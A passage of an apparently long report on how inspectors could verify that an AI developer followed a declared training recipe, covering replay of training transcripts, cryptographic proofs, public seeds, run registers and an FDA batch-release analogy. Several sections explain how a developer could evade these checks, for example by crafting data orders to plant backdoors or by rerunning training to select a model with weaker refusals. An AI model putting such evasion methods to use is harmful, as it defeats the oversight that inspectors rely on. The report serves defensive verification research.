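One way to save money is to replicate the recipe with smaller models. Training cost grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a run with a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the tokens costs about a hundredth as much. Using smaller models assumes that the spread at small scale predicts the spread at full scale. Some evidence supports this assumption. Chang and colleagues found similar differences between pretraining runs at three model sizes, and *The FID Lottery* describes the relative spread among image generators as independent of scale.

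An upper bound on the outlier rate calculated from smaller models may not hold for larger ones. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five sizes and looked for runs with unusual accuracy. They found only two, both at the largest size, 410 million weights, and both had sudden jumps in prediction error during training. Someone who had studied only the four smaller sizes would have seen no outliers in 40 runs and calculated a bound of about 7 percent, although the rate at the largest size was two in ten.

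Small or short runs may also lack the ability that the study is about. After 210 billion tokens, Madaan and colleagues' models still scored at chance level on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A model with 13 billion weights, trained on the same data mix, improved suddenly at around 800 billion tokens. Replicates that stop before such a jump can't be used to measure how much the ability varies after it. Short runs can also exaggerate variation. Jordan's image classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.56 points after four passes through the data but only 0.15 after 64.

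Repeating only the post-training takes even less compute, but it relies on the assumption that the pretrained checkpoint contributes little to the variation, which the jailbreak study contradicts. If the recipe specifies one checkpoint and the certificate covers only models built from it, the assumption is unnecessary, and 59 clean post-training runs support a 5 percent bound for that checkpoint.

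A third option is to branch late, by copying a partly pretrained model and finishing each copy with a different data order. This assumes that chance events before the branch matter little, but they mattered a lot in Yang and Park's experiment. The researchers fine-tuned earlier checkpoints with equal prediction error, some from only about a third of the way through pretraining. How well a model generalized when fine-tuned from its earlier checkpoint correlated at 0.84 with how well it generalized when fine-tuned from its final one. Copies branched from one such checkpoint would have shared most of the chance effects on generalization, so comparing them would have understated the variation.

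Lu and colleagues found that late changes can still have an effect, but they gave their copies different kinds of text, not the same text in a new order. A developer who wants to rely on branching could test it on a model small enough to train in full several times, by comparing the spread among branches with the spread among full runs. The result might not carry over to the larger model.

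## What replaying a training run can prove

Replicates show how much a recipe's outcomes vary, but an inspector also needs to know whether the developer followed that recipe for the model being inspected. An attestation is checkable evidence that the developer did. In the most direct kind, the developer hands over a training transcript (the data, code, settings and saved checkpoints), and a verifier retrains selected parts of the run to see whether each checkpoint leads to the next.

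### Checking a transcript

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced this use of transcripts. It builds on "proof of learning", an earlier method for showing that someone did the work of training a model and so has a claim to own it. Its verifier faces a more determined opponent, who may use more computing power to forge a transcript than honest training would have required.

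The developer saves a checkpoint after each segment of training. To check segment i, the verifier loads the checkpoint W(i−1), trains on the data that the developer lists for that segment, and arrives at weights Ŵ(i). Hardware nondeterminism means that these will not exactly match the developer's own checkpoint W(i), so the verifier calculates a normalized distance and accepts the segment if

‖Ŵ(i) − W(i)‖ / [½ (‖Ŵ(i) − W(i−1)‖ + ‖W(i) − W(i−1)‖)] < ε

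The bars denote the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. The top of the fraction is how far the replay ended from the developer's checkpoint, and the bottom is the average distance the two versions moved during the segment. If both moved 10 units and ended 1 unit apart, the result is 0.1.

If the tolerance ε is too small, an honest developer fails because the verifier's chips rounded some numbers differently. If it is too large, a dishonest developer can add or skip some data and still pass.

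Retraining every segment would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier retrains only a few and applies a test that needs less computation to the rest. Models briefly fit the data they have just seen better than unseen data. The verifier can measure this advantage on a sample of each segment's data, and the advantage should peak at the checkpoint saved right after that segment. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and in Pythia models with up to one billion weights. Their checks can add as little as 1.3 percent to the computation used for training.

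Spot checks are much better at catching large deviations than small ones. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier retrains 20 at random. If the developer falsified 100 segments, the verifier has about an 88 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 2 percent. Small deviations matter for safety because, as *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out, a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off.

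Choi and colleagues acknowledged that an efficient verifier would almost certainly miss changes to a few data points, and offered the protocol as an "opening proposal" without a proof of security. They also assumed that the verifier could see the data and weights and would keep them secret, which rival states may not accept. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that changes selected predictions while staying within a verifier's limits, and it got past the 2023 protocol in at least one of their tests.

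### Making replays match exactly

The verifier needs a tolerance because honest replays don't always produce identical weights. Deterministic software can make them identical on one type of chip, but the verifier may have another type, which adds numbers in a different order. Fixing the order on both isn't always enough, because chips from different manufacturers can also round low-precision results differently. The standard random number generators on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs also produce different numbers from the same seed.

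Srivastava, Arora and Boneh solved this for small models in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). They computed each intermediate result with extra digits and then rounded it, which removed most hardware differences. Rounding fails when a result lies near a boundary. If one chip computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

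The developer logs the rounding direction only for results near a rounding boundary, where the two chips might round to different values. Copying the direction elsewhere could introduce errors. If the developer's chip computes 2.0001 and the auditor's computes 1.9999, both round to 2, but the auditor would get 1 by copying the developer's "down". Using this method, the researchers exactly reproduced the training of ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, with 117 million, across three types of NVIDIA GPU.

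Exact matches also make disputes easier to settle. The two sides can compare hashes, short codes that change if any weight changes, instead of billions of weights. If their final hashes differ, they compare hashes from halfway through the run, then halfway through the part that contains the disagreement, and so on. For a run of 80,000 steps, about 17 comparisons identify the step where they diverged, and a judge needs to repeat only that step. But the auditor must first replay the whole run, so Srivastava and colleagues intended this method for cases where someone already suspects cheating.

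In September 2026, the company Gensyn extended exact replay to a complete pretraining run. It trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens using 48 GPUs. Gensyn's software performs every sum in the same order on every supported device and derives each random number from the seed and a position. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published hash. One computer could not replay all 80,957 steps, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many independent auditors divide them up.

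Making the run reproducible made training about five times slower than with standard optimized software. Partly for this reason, Gensyn used a tenth as many tokens for Open-1B as the Allen Institute did for OLMo 2 1B, and Open-1B scored lower on benchmarks. Gensyn also published all the data and checkpoints, which a developer of a secret frontier model would not do.

More recent work suggests that the overhead can be reduced. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a sum has the same value in any order if no step needs rounding. In training with 4-bit numbers, a chip's normal arithmetic produces about 99 percent of matrix multiplication results without rounding. The software identifies results that are certain to be exact and computes the others by slower methods. It produced identical training states on AMD and NVIDIA chips over 200 steps with an 8-billion-weight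 model. In tests on three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, it added 12 to 61 percent to the time per step for larger inputs. That is far less than Open-1B's overhead, but nobody has yet shown that the method works for a full pretraining run.

### Comparing gradients

Su and colleagues accept small hardware differences but measure them more carefully than the 2023 protocol does. They compare gradients instead of weights, because some steps in a weight update can shrink a deviation's effect on the weights. They also compare the whole distribution of differences rather than a single average distance, which can hide a large change in a few weights.

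To set the limits, they ran honest training on ten types of GPU and recorded how much the gradients differed. In an audit, the developer commits to its checkpoints before learning which segments the verifier will replay. The method detected every skipped batch, outdated update, drop in numerical precision and data alteration they tried, and it also stopped their adaptive attack. It increased computation by 14.3 percent. In the main tests, it wrongly rejected at most 0.43 percent of honest steps. When they reused limits from a different dataset, it wrongly rejected 1.1 percent of segments.

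The largest language model tested was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, and it was only fine-tuned. The method checks only for deviations that show up in the gradients, and it was not tested against attacks on the optimizer's stored values. Passing the check is therefore good evidence against common kinds of cheating, but it doesn't rule out every change a hostile state might attempt.

### Cryptographic proofs

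A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs, so it could remove the need to show the verifier any data or weights. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) produced such proofs for training steps of image classifiers and small recommender systems.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved training steps for language models with up to 13 billion weights, but only for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. Proving one step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU, plus 156 to 554 seconds to commit to the values involved. The verifier checked the proof in under four seconds.

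If each of the 2.27 million fine-tuning examples for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model needed its own proof at these speeds, one pass through them would take one GPU between 20 and 58 years. A large developer could split the work among thousands of GPUs, but pretraining uses far more data and updates every weight. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), developers can combine the proofs for individual steps into one certificate for a whole run. This makes the result easier to check, but someone still has to prove each step.

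The same work describes a kind of "proof of training" that requires less computation. It shows that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the computation required does not depend on the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving one forward pass, the computation that turns a text into predictions, takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with between one and two billion weights. A proof about a finished model's predictions can show an inspector how well the model fits some data, but many different procedures could have produced the same fit.

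### Reinforcement learning

Srivastava and colleagues point out that the 2023 protocol covers only supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, a full replay also has to reproduce every response the model trained on. A tiny rounding difference can change one token and therefore everything after it.

Developers also tend to use one program to generate responses and another to compute the updates. With the same weights, the two programs give slightly different probabilities for the same token. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, removed this mismatch in models with 30 to 35 billion weights with almost no loss of speed. They replaced some sums with integer addition, which gives the same result in any order, and split other calculations so that no partial sums had to be combined.

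The more reproducible software also made training more stable. With standard software, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3 percent to 2.2 percent by step 300, while the model trained with the new software kept improving. Developers may therefore adopt more reproducible software for their own benefit, which would make an inspector's work easier.

Other projects have made whole reinforcement learning runs repeatable. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that Thinking Machines Lab did this with a project called slime, and vLLM's *Reproducibility* page gives settings for repeating a run exactly on a model with half a billion weights. This work is useful for building an attestation protocol, but it doesn't specify what the developer must commit to in advance, or how a verifier should choose segments and judge the results. Attestation for reinforcement learning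 therefore still appears to be an open problem.

A verifier could treat the logged responses as fixed data and replay only the updates. This would check the arithmetic but not whether the model wrote the responses, so a developer could insert its own text undetected. Detecting this would require the log to record the random draws and which version of the weights produced each token, since the weights can change mid-response.

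### Why a seed does not identify a model

The developer could instead publish its code, data and seed so that the inspector can repeat the run from the beginning. The two same-seed reruns by Chang and colleagues show how close such a repeat comes to the original. The table gives the correlations between models' responses to jailbreaks.

| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
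|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The same pretraining seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, but different seeds | 0.814 |

Using the same seed closed only about a sixth of the gap between separate runs and a shared run. Even the two reruns, which used the same type of hardware and the same software, correlated at only 0.851. The original run and both reruns all used the same seed, so the exact size of the effect could differ for other seeds.

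With ordinary software, then, publishing a seed does not identify a model. An inspector who repeated the whole run would get a different model and could not tell from the mismatch whether the developer had cheated. The inspector would also learn little more about the original from jailbreak tests on the repeat than from tests on a model trained with a new seed.

Checking a training run in short segments gives numerical differences little time to grow, because each replay starts from one of the developer's own checkpoints. It also examines the run that produced the model, including the effects of that run's rounding errors. The seed, code and data together determine the weights only when the software is exactly reproducible, as Gensyn's is.

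### What a successful replay establishes

A successful replay supports the specific claim that these weights came from this data by this procedure. For that claim to cover the whole run, each segment must start where the previous one ended, the first checkpoint must be the declared starting point, and the last must be the model the developer uses. If the verifier checked only some segments, the claim holds only with some probability, and if the verifier allowed a tolerance, it holds only to within some margin.

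The replay does not show that this model is safe, or that another run of the recipe would be as safe. If training on the declared data produces a harmful behavior, an accurate replay will reproduce it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that their proofs do not protect against poisoned data, and the same limit applies to dispositions the developer did not intend. An inspector can still use the verified data and checkpoints to decide where to look for such problems.

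## Keeping the seed and data order out of the developer's hands

A replay can confirm that a developer trained on the declared data in the declared order, but it can't show why the developer used that order. If a recipe leaves the choice of seed open, a developer can follow it exactly and still influence which model comes out. There are three ways to do this:

- In crafting, the developer arranges the data order or the starting weights to produce a particular effect.
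- In covert selection, the developer trains several models honestly and keeps one with a property the inspector would object to.
- In good-faith selection, the developer trains several models honestly and keeps the one with the best test scores, believing it to be the best model.

In each case the developer can hand over a genuine transcript, and every segment the inspector replays will match.

### Crafting an order

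Whoever controls the data order has some control over the finished model. Shumailov and colleagues changed what small image and text classifiers learned by changing only the order of the data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer who controls only the training algorithm's random numbers can hide a flaw in some simple kinds of model and still pass a check that the trainer followed the algorithm.

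There doesn't seem to be a published demonstration of a comparable attack on a large language model using order alone. The nearest result is from Lu and colleagues, whose model with one billion weights kept more of its refusals when the safety material came last. This shows that order can affect a safety behavior, but the researchers swapped two large blocks of text, which an inspector could see by reading the recipe. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the position of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data mattered for a model with 8 billion weights, but the researchers had also altered the data. Random shuffling did not protect the model, so the data still needs to be checked even when its order is controlled.

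When the training data is fixed, an inspector can take the choice of seed and data order away from the developer with little effort, and so doesn't have to know whether such attacks work on large models. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this: the verifier supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them properly, or several servers generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. They add that this only helps when the trainer is following someone else's instructions. A trainer who also designs the procedure is much harder to constrain.

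### A seed derived from the data

Choi and colleagues proposed that the data itself should determine the seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s(rand))

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H turns any input into an unpredictable hash, and ∘ means joining hashes end to end. The last term, s(rand), is a 32-bit number that the developer picks. The method has four steps:

1. The developer fixes the dataset and hashes every example.
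2. The developer joins these hashes, adds the 32-bit number and hashes the result to get the seed.
3. Publicly known generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the data order.
4. The verifier repeats the calculation and checks that the developer used those weights and that order.

The verifier needs only the hashes of the examples for the last step. Choi and colleagues' test of how well each checkpoint fits its most recent data shows only whether an example was in the right segment. To check the order within a segment, the verifier has to retrain that segment.

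Changing a single bit in one example gives a completely different seed, and so an unrelated data order. A developer therefore can't design examples to suit a known position in training, because the position isn't known until the examples are final. Choi and colleagues mainly wanted to stop a developer from inventing a second, false dataset that would appear to lead to the same finished model, but the method also makes it much harder to craft examples for a particular order.

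Choi and colleagues' method does not prevent a developer from training repeatedly and keeping the run it prefers. The method includes a 32-bit number so that developers can run several experiments on the same data, and this number allows about 4.3 billion different seeds. That is far more than a developer needs to select among runs, though too few to search for a particular data order, since even 20 examples can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

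Removing the number would not solve this, because the developer could still get a new seed by deleting a comma from one document. Under the formula, listing the same examples in a different initial order would also work. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' protocol prevents reordering from changing the seed by sorting the hashes before using them, but sorting alone would not stop the developer from getting new seeds through small edits to the data.

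### What covert selection costs

Suppose that a share p of honest runs has the property the developer wants. The chance that at least one of n independent runs has it is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the developer needs 1/p runs on average to find the first.

| Share of runs with the property | Average runs needed | Runs for an even chance | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 29 |
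| 1% | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |

Exploiting a small failure rate takes fewer training runs than ruling it out. An honest developer needs 299 runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a recipe fails at most 1 percent of the time. If the true rate is 1 percent, a dishonest developer looking for a bad run has an even chance of finding one within 69 runs.

By selecting among runs, a developer can only get properties that arise by chance. A run without tampering will almost never produce a backdoor that responds to one specific phrase, so a developer who wants one would have to tamper with the training. Selection is better suited to broader tendencies, such as weaker refusals. The developer also needs a private test for the property, and the property must either go undetected by the inspector's tests or stay within the limits the inspector allows.

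The cost depends on which stage the developer repeats. Repeating a frontier pretraining run 69 times would be far too expensive. Repeating only the last part of pretraining is cheaper. If that part takes a tenth of the total, as it did for Tice and colleagues, 69 repeats cost about as much as seven full runs. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training are cheaper still, and a large developer could easily repeat them 69 times.

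However, these low-compute stages seem to offer limited control. In the jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues, the post-training seed mainly affected how often a model failed to refuse. Their rough variance estimates imply that this seed alone gives the failure rate a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, as scored by their automated grader. The worst of 69 runs would typically be about 5 points above the average. That could matter if the average is close to a safety limit, but it would not turn a model that usually refuses into one that usually complies.

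A developer who could choose the fine-tuning seed would have a wider range of results to pick from with a borderline checkpoint, like the few in Yang and Park's experiment whose results depended heavily on the seed.

Reinforcement learning may be the most attractive stage for a developer to repeat until a run gives the result it wants. In the experiment by Soubki and colleagues, some runs of a single recipe learned to follow wrong suggestions almost every time, while others did not. A developer would need only three attempts on average to get a property that appears in a third of runs. But the model in the experiment was tiny, and long reinforcement learning runs are expensive. It is unknown whether a frontier developer could afford enough repeats and would find enough variation among them.

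### Why a lucky score may not last

Developers often pick the best of several training runs in good faith. *Position* (2026), which argues for making machine learning research easier to verify, lists picking the best checkpoint from several training attempts among the bad practices that may explain why nobody can reproduce some results. Standard software doesn't prevent this. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) found that the major machine learning frameworks have no agreed policy for setting seeds. Some code takes the seed from a fixed piece of text or the computer's clock.

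A run can score highest because it is better or because the test happened to suit it. If these two effects are independent, the expected correlation between the runs' scores on two similar tests of equal length is

r = V(real) / (V(real) + V(luck))

where V(real) is the variance of true quality across runs and V(luck) is the variance due to the choice of test questions. A run that beats the average by z standard deviations on one test should beat it by about r × z on the next.

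*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, a January 2026 study, shows how much r can differ between tasks. For each of two image datasets, the researchers trained ten small models that differed only in their seeds, then tried to prove each model's robustness on two sets of 50 images.

The correlation between the two sets was at least 96.6 percent for handwritten digits. For images of frost on Mars, it ranged from 31.1 to 83.4 percent, depending on how large a change to the image the proof had to cover. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. On a second test, at the lowest correlation for each task, the best digit model would average about 1.49 standard deviations above the mean and the best Mars model only about 0.48.

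The difference makes sense given how much the models varied. The standard deviation of the share of images with a successful proof reached 28.9 percentage points for the digit models, far more than luck with 50 images could produce. In the Mars case with the lowest correlation, it was only 5.9 points, so luck could account for much of it. That correlation, 31.1 percent, is also very imprecise because it comes from ten models, and a standard calculation gives a 95 percent interval from about −40 to 79 percent. The study is good evidence that a lucky seed's advantage sometimes fails to carry over, but not of how often this happens.

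Other studies found the same problem in different settings:

- *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examined programs that detect unusual graphs. Reporting the best of three seeds instead of their mean raised the average score by 2.57 points. For two of the programs, the benefit of picking a good checkpoint disappeared entirely when the researchers made the choice using a different seed.
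- *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested ways for a language model to improve itself. With one seed, a method based on majority voting gained 20 of 175 problems and lost 11. With two others it gained 19 and lost 29, and gained 18 and lost 24. A developer who saw only the first run would have adopted a method that usually did harm.
- *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how the inflation grows with the number of seeds, using 1,965 datasets and a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. For random forests, which combine many partly random decision trees, reporting the best seed added 0.012 with five seeds and 0.026 with 100. For logistic regression, whose training always reaches the same solution, it added nothing.

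*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulates a more flagrant version, which it calls seed hacking. A researcher runs a method ten times and reports only the best three results. If results are normally distributed, those three average about 1.07 standard deviations above the method's true mean, so a method can seem to beat an identical one.

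According to the January 2026 study, choosing a seed after seeing the results amounts to tuning the model on its test. The winning score therefore shouldn't be treated as an estimate of how the model will do on new inputs. The study rejects the argument that an inspector certifies a particular model, so it shouldn't matter how the developer found it. That argument is partly right, because a proof that a model handles a certain image correctly stays valid however the developer chose the model, and when r is high, picking the best run does give a better model.

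Repeated attempts can also make a strict test much weaker. Suppose a bad recipe produces an unsafe model 95 percent of the time, and a test catches 90 percent of unsafe models and passes every safe one. A single run has only a 14.5 percent chance of passing. But a developer who keeps rerunning the recipe until a model passes will need about seven attempts on average, and about two thirds of the models that pass will be unsafe. The developer may sincerely believe that it has fixed the problem, but an inspector who saw the earlier failures would have evidence that the recipe usually produces unsafe models.

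### Comparing the defenses

No single defense covers all three ways of influencing the result.

| Defense | Crafted order | Covert selection | Lucky test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public seed, drawn after the developer fixes the data | Prevents it | Prevents it only if the developer gets one draw and rerunning gives the same model | Prevents choosing the luckiest run, under the same conditions |
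| Run register, checked against computing use | No effect | Exposes it if the extra runs are large enough to notice | Shows how many runs the developer chose from |
| Fresh tests of the chosen model | Catches it only if the tests trigger the effect | Catches it only if the tests measure the property | Gives an unbiased new score |

### Seeds from a public source

The surest way to keep a developer from choosing the seed is to use a random number generated after the data is final. Public randomness beacons, such as one run by the US standards agency NIST, publish unpredictable numbers on a schedule. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes how auditors can publish a statement S of what they will sample, wait for a later beacon value R, and use Hash(S ‖ R) as the seed, where ‖ means joining the two. Some election audits similarly fix a list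 of all the ballots before publicly drawing a random sample to recount.

For training, S would contain a hash of the dataset and the full recipe, including the learning rate, the number of steps and the rules for handling crashes. The developer can still choose anything missing from S after learning the seed. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use this approach in their zero-knowledge protocol. The trainer first publishes hashes of the data, and a public source of random bits then sets the data order.

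A public seed also makes a training record harder to forge. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving that a model has forgotten certain data, points out that a forger normally searches for batches whose updates imitate those of the real training. If public randomness sets the batches, a forger with a dataset of one million examples and a batch size of 1,000 has only 1,000 batches per pass to choose from.

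*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives the seed from the latest block of a blockchain and the trainer's identity. The trainer then commits to its weights after each stage, and a verifier replays a few randomly chosen stages. The basic scheme aims to make cheating unprofitable for a trainer who works for a reward, not to catch every cheat. That guarantee is too weak for an inspector from another state, since a government that wants a dangerous model may not care about losing the reward.

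A developer can still get around a public seed by drawing a new one. If it dislikes the result, it can change one document, publish a new statement and wait for the next beacon value. Under the blockchain scheme, it could wait for the next block or train under a subsidiary's name. An agreement therefore has to limit the number of draws or require the developer to account for each one. A complete ban on new draws would be harsh on honest developers, whose runs can fail for technical reasons.

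A developer could also get around a fixed seed by changing hardware. Srivastava and colleagues found that training diverged across three types of GPU even with the same software version, the same seed and the software's deterministic settings turned on. Chang and colleagues' same-seed reruns differed from one another nearly as much as runs with new seeds. With ordinary software, a developer bound to one seed could therefore repeat the training run and keep the model it preferred.

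Exactly reproducible software closes this gap, since every repeat gives the same weights. But if the developer could still choose the seed, it would also make selection easier. The developer could try 69 seeds in secret, declare the best one and reproduce that run exactly for the inspector. Exact reproducibility and a public seed therefore work much better together than separately. With both, trying seeds in secret is of little use because the developer can't know which seed it will get.

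### A register of runs

A run register lists every run a developer starts under a recipe, including those it abandons or rejects. The inspector can use the register to check whether the finished model was the only one or the best of 69.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the closest existing system, which was designed for scientific research. Before the official run, a scientist posts a "blueprint" with the data, architecture, settings and procedure. During training, the scientist commits to each batch of checkpoints on a tamper-evident ledger, and a second scientist then checks random segments. The ledger keeps every blueprint and its verdict, so a rejected attempt stays visible.

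The protocol doesn't show what happened before the blueprint. Nguyen and colleagues let scientists explore freely off the ledger, because few people know the right settings before they have tried some. That suits their purpose, but it would let a developer hide the runs that an inspector wants to count. The protocol as they describe it also doesn't require the checked segments to lead to the submitted model, so a scientist could commit to one run and hand in the model from another. The researchers tested models with at most 500,000 weights and had not yet built the ledger commitments.

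To find unregistered runs, inspectors would need evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as readings from meters on its chips. Suppose the meters show 10 million chip-hours in a year, and the developer's registered runs and other declared work account for 9.5 million. The missing 500,000 chip-hours are too few for a pretraining run that takes 2 million, but enough for 100 post-training runs of 5,000 each. The register is therefore least reliable for the later stages of training, where covert selection is practical, and most reliable for pretraining, where it would take too much compute anyway. It also fails if the developer has chips that the inspectors don't know about. No one seems to have tested such a register against real records of computing use.

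Even an incomplete register helps with good-faith selection, because an honest developer has no reason to hide its failed runs. For example, *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a small self-funded study of data ordering, reports that one of six seeds tried with its main method stalled at 20 to 25 percent accuracy. Its author chose a seed for the main experiments because it was about average, not the best.

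### Fresh tests for the chosen model

If the developer has already chosen the model, testing it on unseen questions gives a score that the choice could not have inflated. The inspector can again use a public beacon to draw the questions from a pool fixed in advance, so that the developer can't predict them and the inspector can't pick them to get a desired result.

A developer can still get an unsafe model past the inspector by making enough attempts. If each unsafe model has a 10 percent chance of passing a fresh test, a developer who submits ten has about a 65 percent chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Using new questions each time doesn't prevent this, so the inspector has to count every submission.

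Fresh questions also can't reveal a property that the test doesn't measure. A developer who selected a model for a hidden weakness would expect the model to pass the test, and may have rejected candidates that seemed likely to fail.

### Reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer can't hash data that doesn't exist yet. The same problem limits seeds drawn from a beacon, because a developer can fix the prompts in advance but not the responses.

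A public seed could in principle still control the random draws. If the software derived each draw from the seed and the token's position, the developer could not resample a response it disliked without creating a mismatch that a replay would reveal. This would require both text generation and training to be exactly reproducible. The recipe would also need to fix which responses go into which batch, since otherwise an engineer could change the data by pausing a machine. If another language model grades the responses, its random draws would need to be derived in the same way.

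Until someone builds and tests such a system, inspectors of reinforcement learning would have to rely mainly on the run register and fresh tests. Neither requires the data to exist in advance, but the register is poor at detecting small runs, and the tests are unlikely to reveal properties that nobody thought to measure.

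## How drug makers combine process validation with batch release

Drug regulators have long dealt with a problem like the inspector's. A factory makes a medicine in batches, each the output of one production cycle. The batches vary even though the procedure is fixed, and tests of the finished product can miss dangerous defects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore requires manufacturers to show in advance that the procedure reliably yields acceptable batches (process validation) and to test each batch before selling it.

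US law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if the drug passes every test. The manufacturer must also reject any batch that fails its tests, however thoroughly it has validated the process.

### The three stages of process validation

Law and regulation require drug makers to validate their processes. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011), which the agency still lists as final, gives nonbinding guidance on how to do this and divides the work into three stages.

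The first is process design, in which the manufacturer works out how to make the drug at commercial scale. The manufacturer must learn where variation comes from, how large it is and how it affects the product, and then control it in proportion to the risk. Manufacturers often run experiments that change several inputs together, such as ingredient properties and machine settings, because inputs can interact. They can use small-scale versions of the process if they understand how these differ from the commercial one. FDA does not generally expect them to push a process until it fails.

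In process qualification, the manufacturer shows that the design works in practice. It checks the building and equipment, including how they perform during stoppages and restarts. It then makes commercial-scale batches under normal conditions with its regular staff, and samples them more heavily than it will in routine production. A protocol written beforehand sets the tests, passing criteria and statistical methods. The manufacturer can't leave out data without a documented scientific reason, and it normally has to complete this stage before selling anything.

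Continued process verification lasts as long as the manufacturer makes the drug. The manufacturer must show that the process stays under control by collecting data on materials and products and looking for trends within and between batches. FDA recommends continuing the heavier sampling until the data are sufficient to estimate the variability well. After a significant change to the process, the manufacturer may have to return to design and qualification.

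### How many batches are enough

Many manufacturers came to believe that three successful batches validate a process. In FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations*, the agency admits that its earlier guidance encouraged this idea. FDA now sets no minimum number of batches and expects each manufacturer to justify the number it chooses. According to RAPS's *PIC/S updates guideline on process qualification and validation studies*, an international group of drug inspectorates has also dropped its three-batch requirement and says that a more variable process should normally need more batches.

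Three successful batches are weak evidence by themselves, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 percent. They are more convincing when they confirm a result the manufacturer already had good reason to expect. FDA's *Process Validation Requirements for Drug Products and Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients*, a policy guide on enforcement, states that a manufacturer should identify and control all critical sources of variability before making these batches. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the design stage.

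FDA is more flexible when batches are scarce. For cell and gene therapies, it may accept data from fewer qualification batches if the manufacturer understands the process well or has experience with similar products. It may also allow "concurrent release", in which a manufacturer sells early batches before it has finished qualifying the process. FDA expects this to be rare and intends it for drugs that few patients need, drugs that decay quickly and essential drugs in short supply. The manufacturer must justify the decision, test each batch adequately, monitor the batches it has sold and be ready to act quickly if something goes wrong.

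### Releasing each batch

The main release rule is 21 CFR 211.165, the section of the Code of Federal Regulations on *Testing and release for distribution*. In the version current in August 2026, the manufacturer must test each batch in a laboratory to confirm that it meets its final specifications, including the identity and strength of every active ingredient. The manufacturer must also document how accurate, sensitive and reproducible its tests are. It may reprocess a failed batch, but the reprocessed material must meet the same standards.

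The manufacturer's quality unit must also review the production records before releasing a batch. If it finds an unexplained discrepancy, it must investigate that batch and any others that may share the problem. Each release therefore depends on both records showing that the manufacturer followed the procedure for that batch and tests of the product.

Manufacturers can't retest a batch until it passes. FDA gives the example of a non-sterile drug that contains too many microbes at first but meets the limit two weeks later, after its preservative has killed some of them. The manufacturer must still reject it based on the initial result. A batch of a sterile drug that fails its test must also be rejected, unless the evidence clearly shows that the laboratory caused the contamination, which makes the test invalid. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from rerunning a safety test until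 the model passed by chance.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) also requires makers of biological products, such as vaccines, to test every lot (batch) once all the manufacturing steps that could affect the result are complete. An AI inspector would need the same rule, because later training can undo earlier safety training.

FDA can also require official lot release under 21 CFR 610.2, which lets it demand samples and test results from any lot. Once FDA notifies a manufacturer that official release applies, the manufacturer can't distribute a lot until FDA releases it. FDA may impose this only when it considers it necessary for the product's safety, purity or potency. According to an FDA procedure, the manufacturer sends a summary that typically contains the lot's test results and manufacturing information. For other products, FDA reviews such summaries under a surveillance program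 instead.

### What a sterility test can detect

Sterility shows why regulators don't rely on batch tests alone. To test a vial, a laboratory typically filters its contents or adds them to a nutrient medium, then waits 14 days to see whether anything grows. The test uses up the vial, so the manufacturer can test only a small sample.

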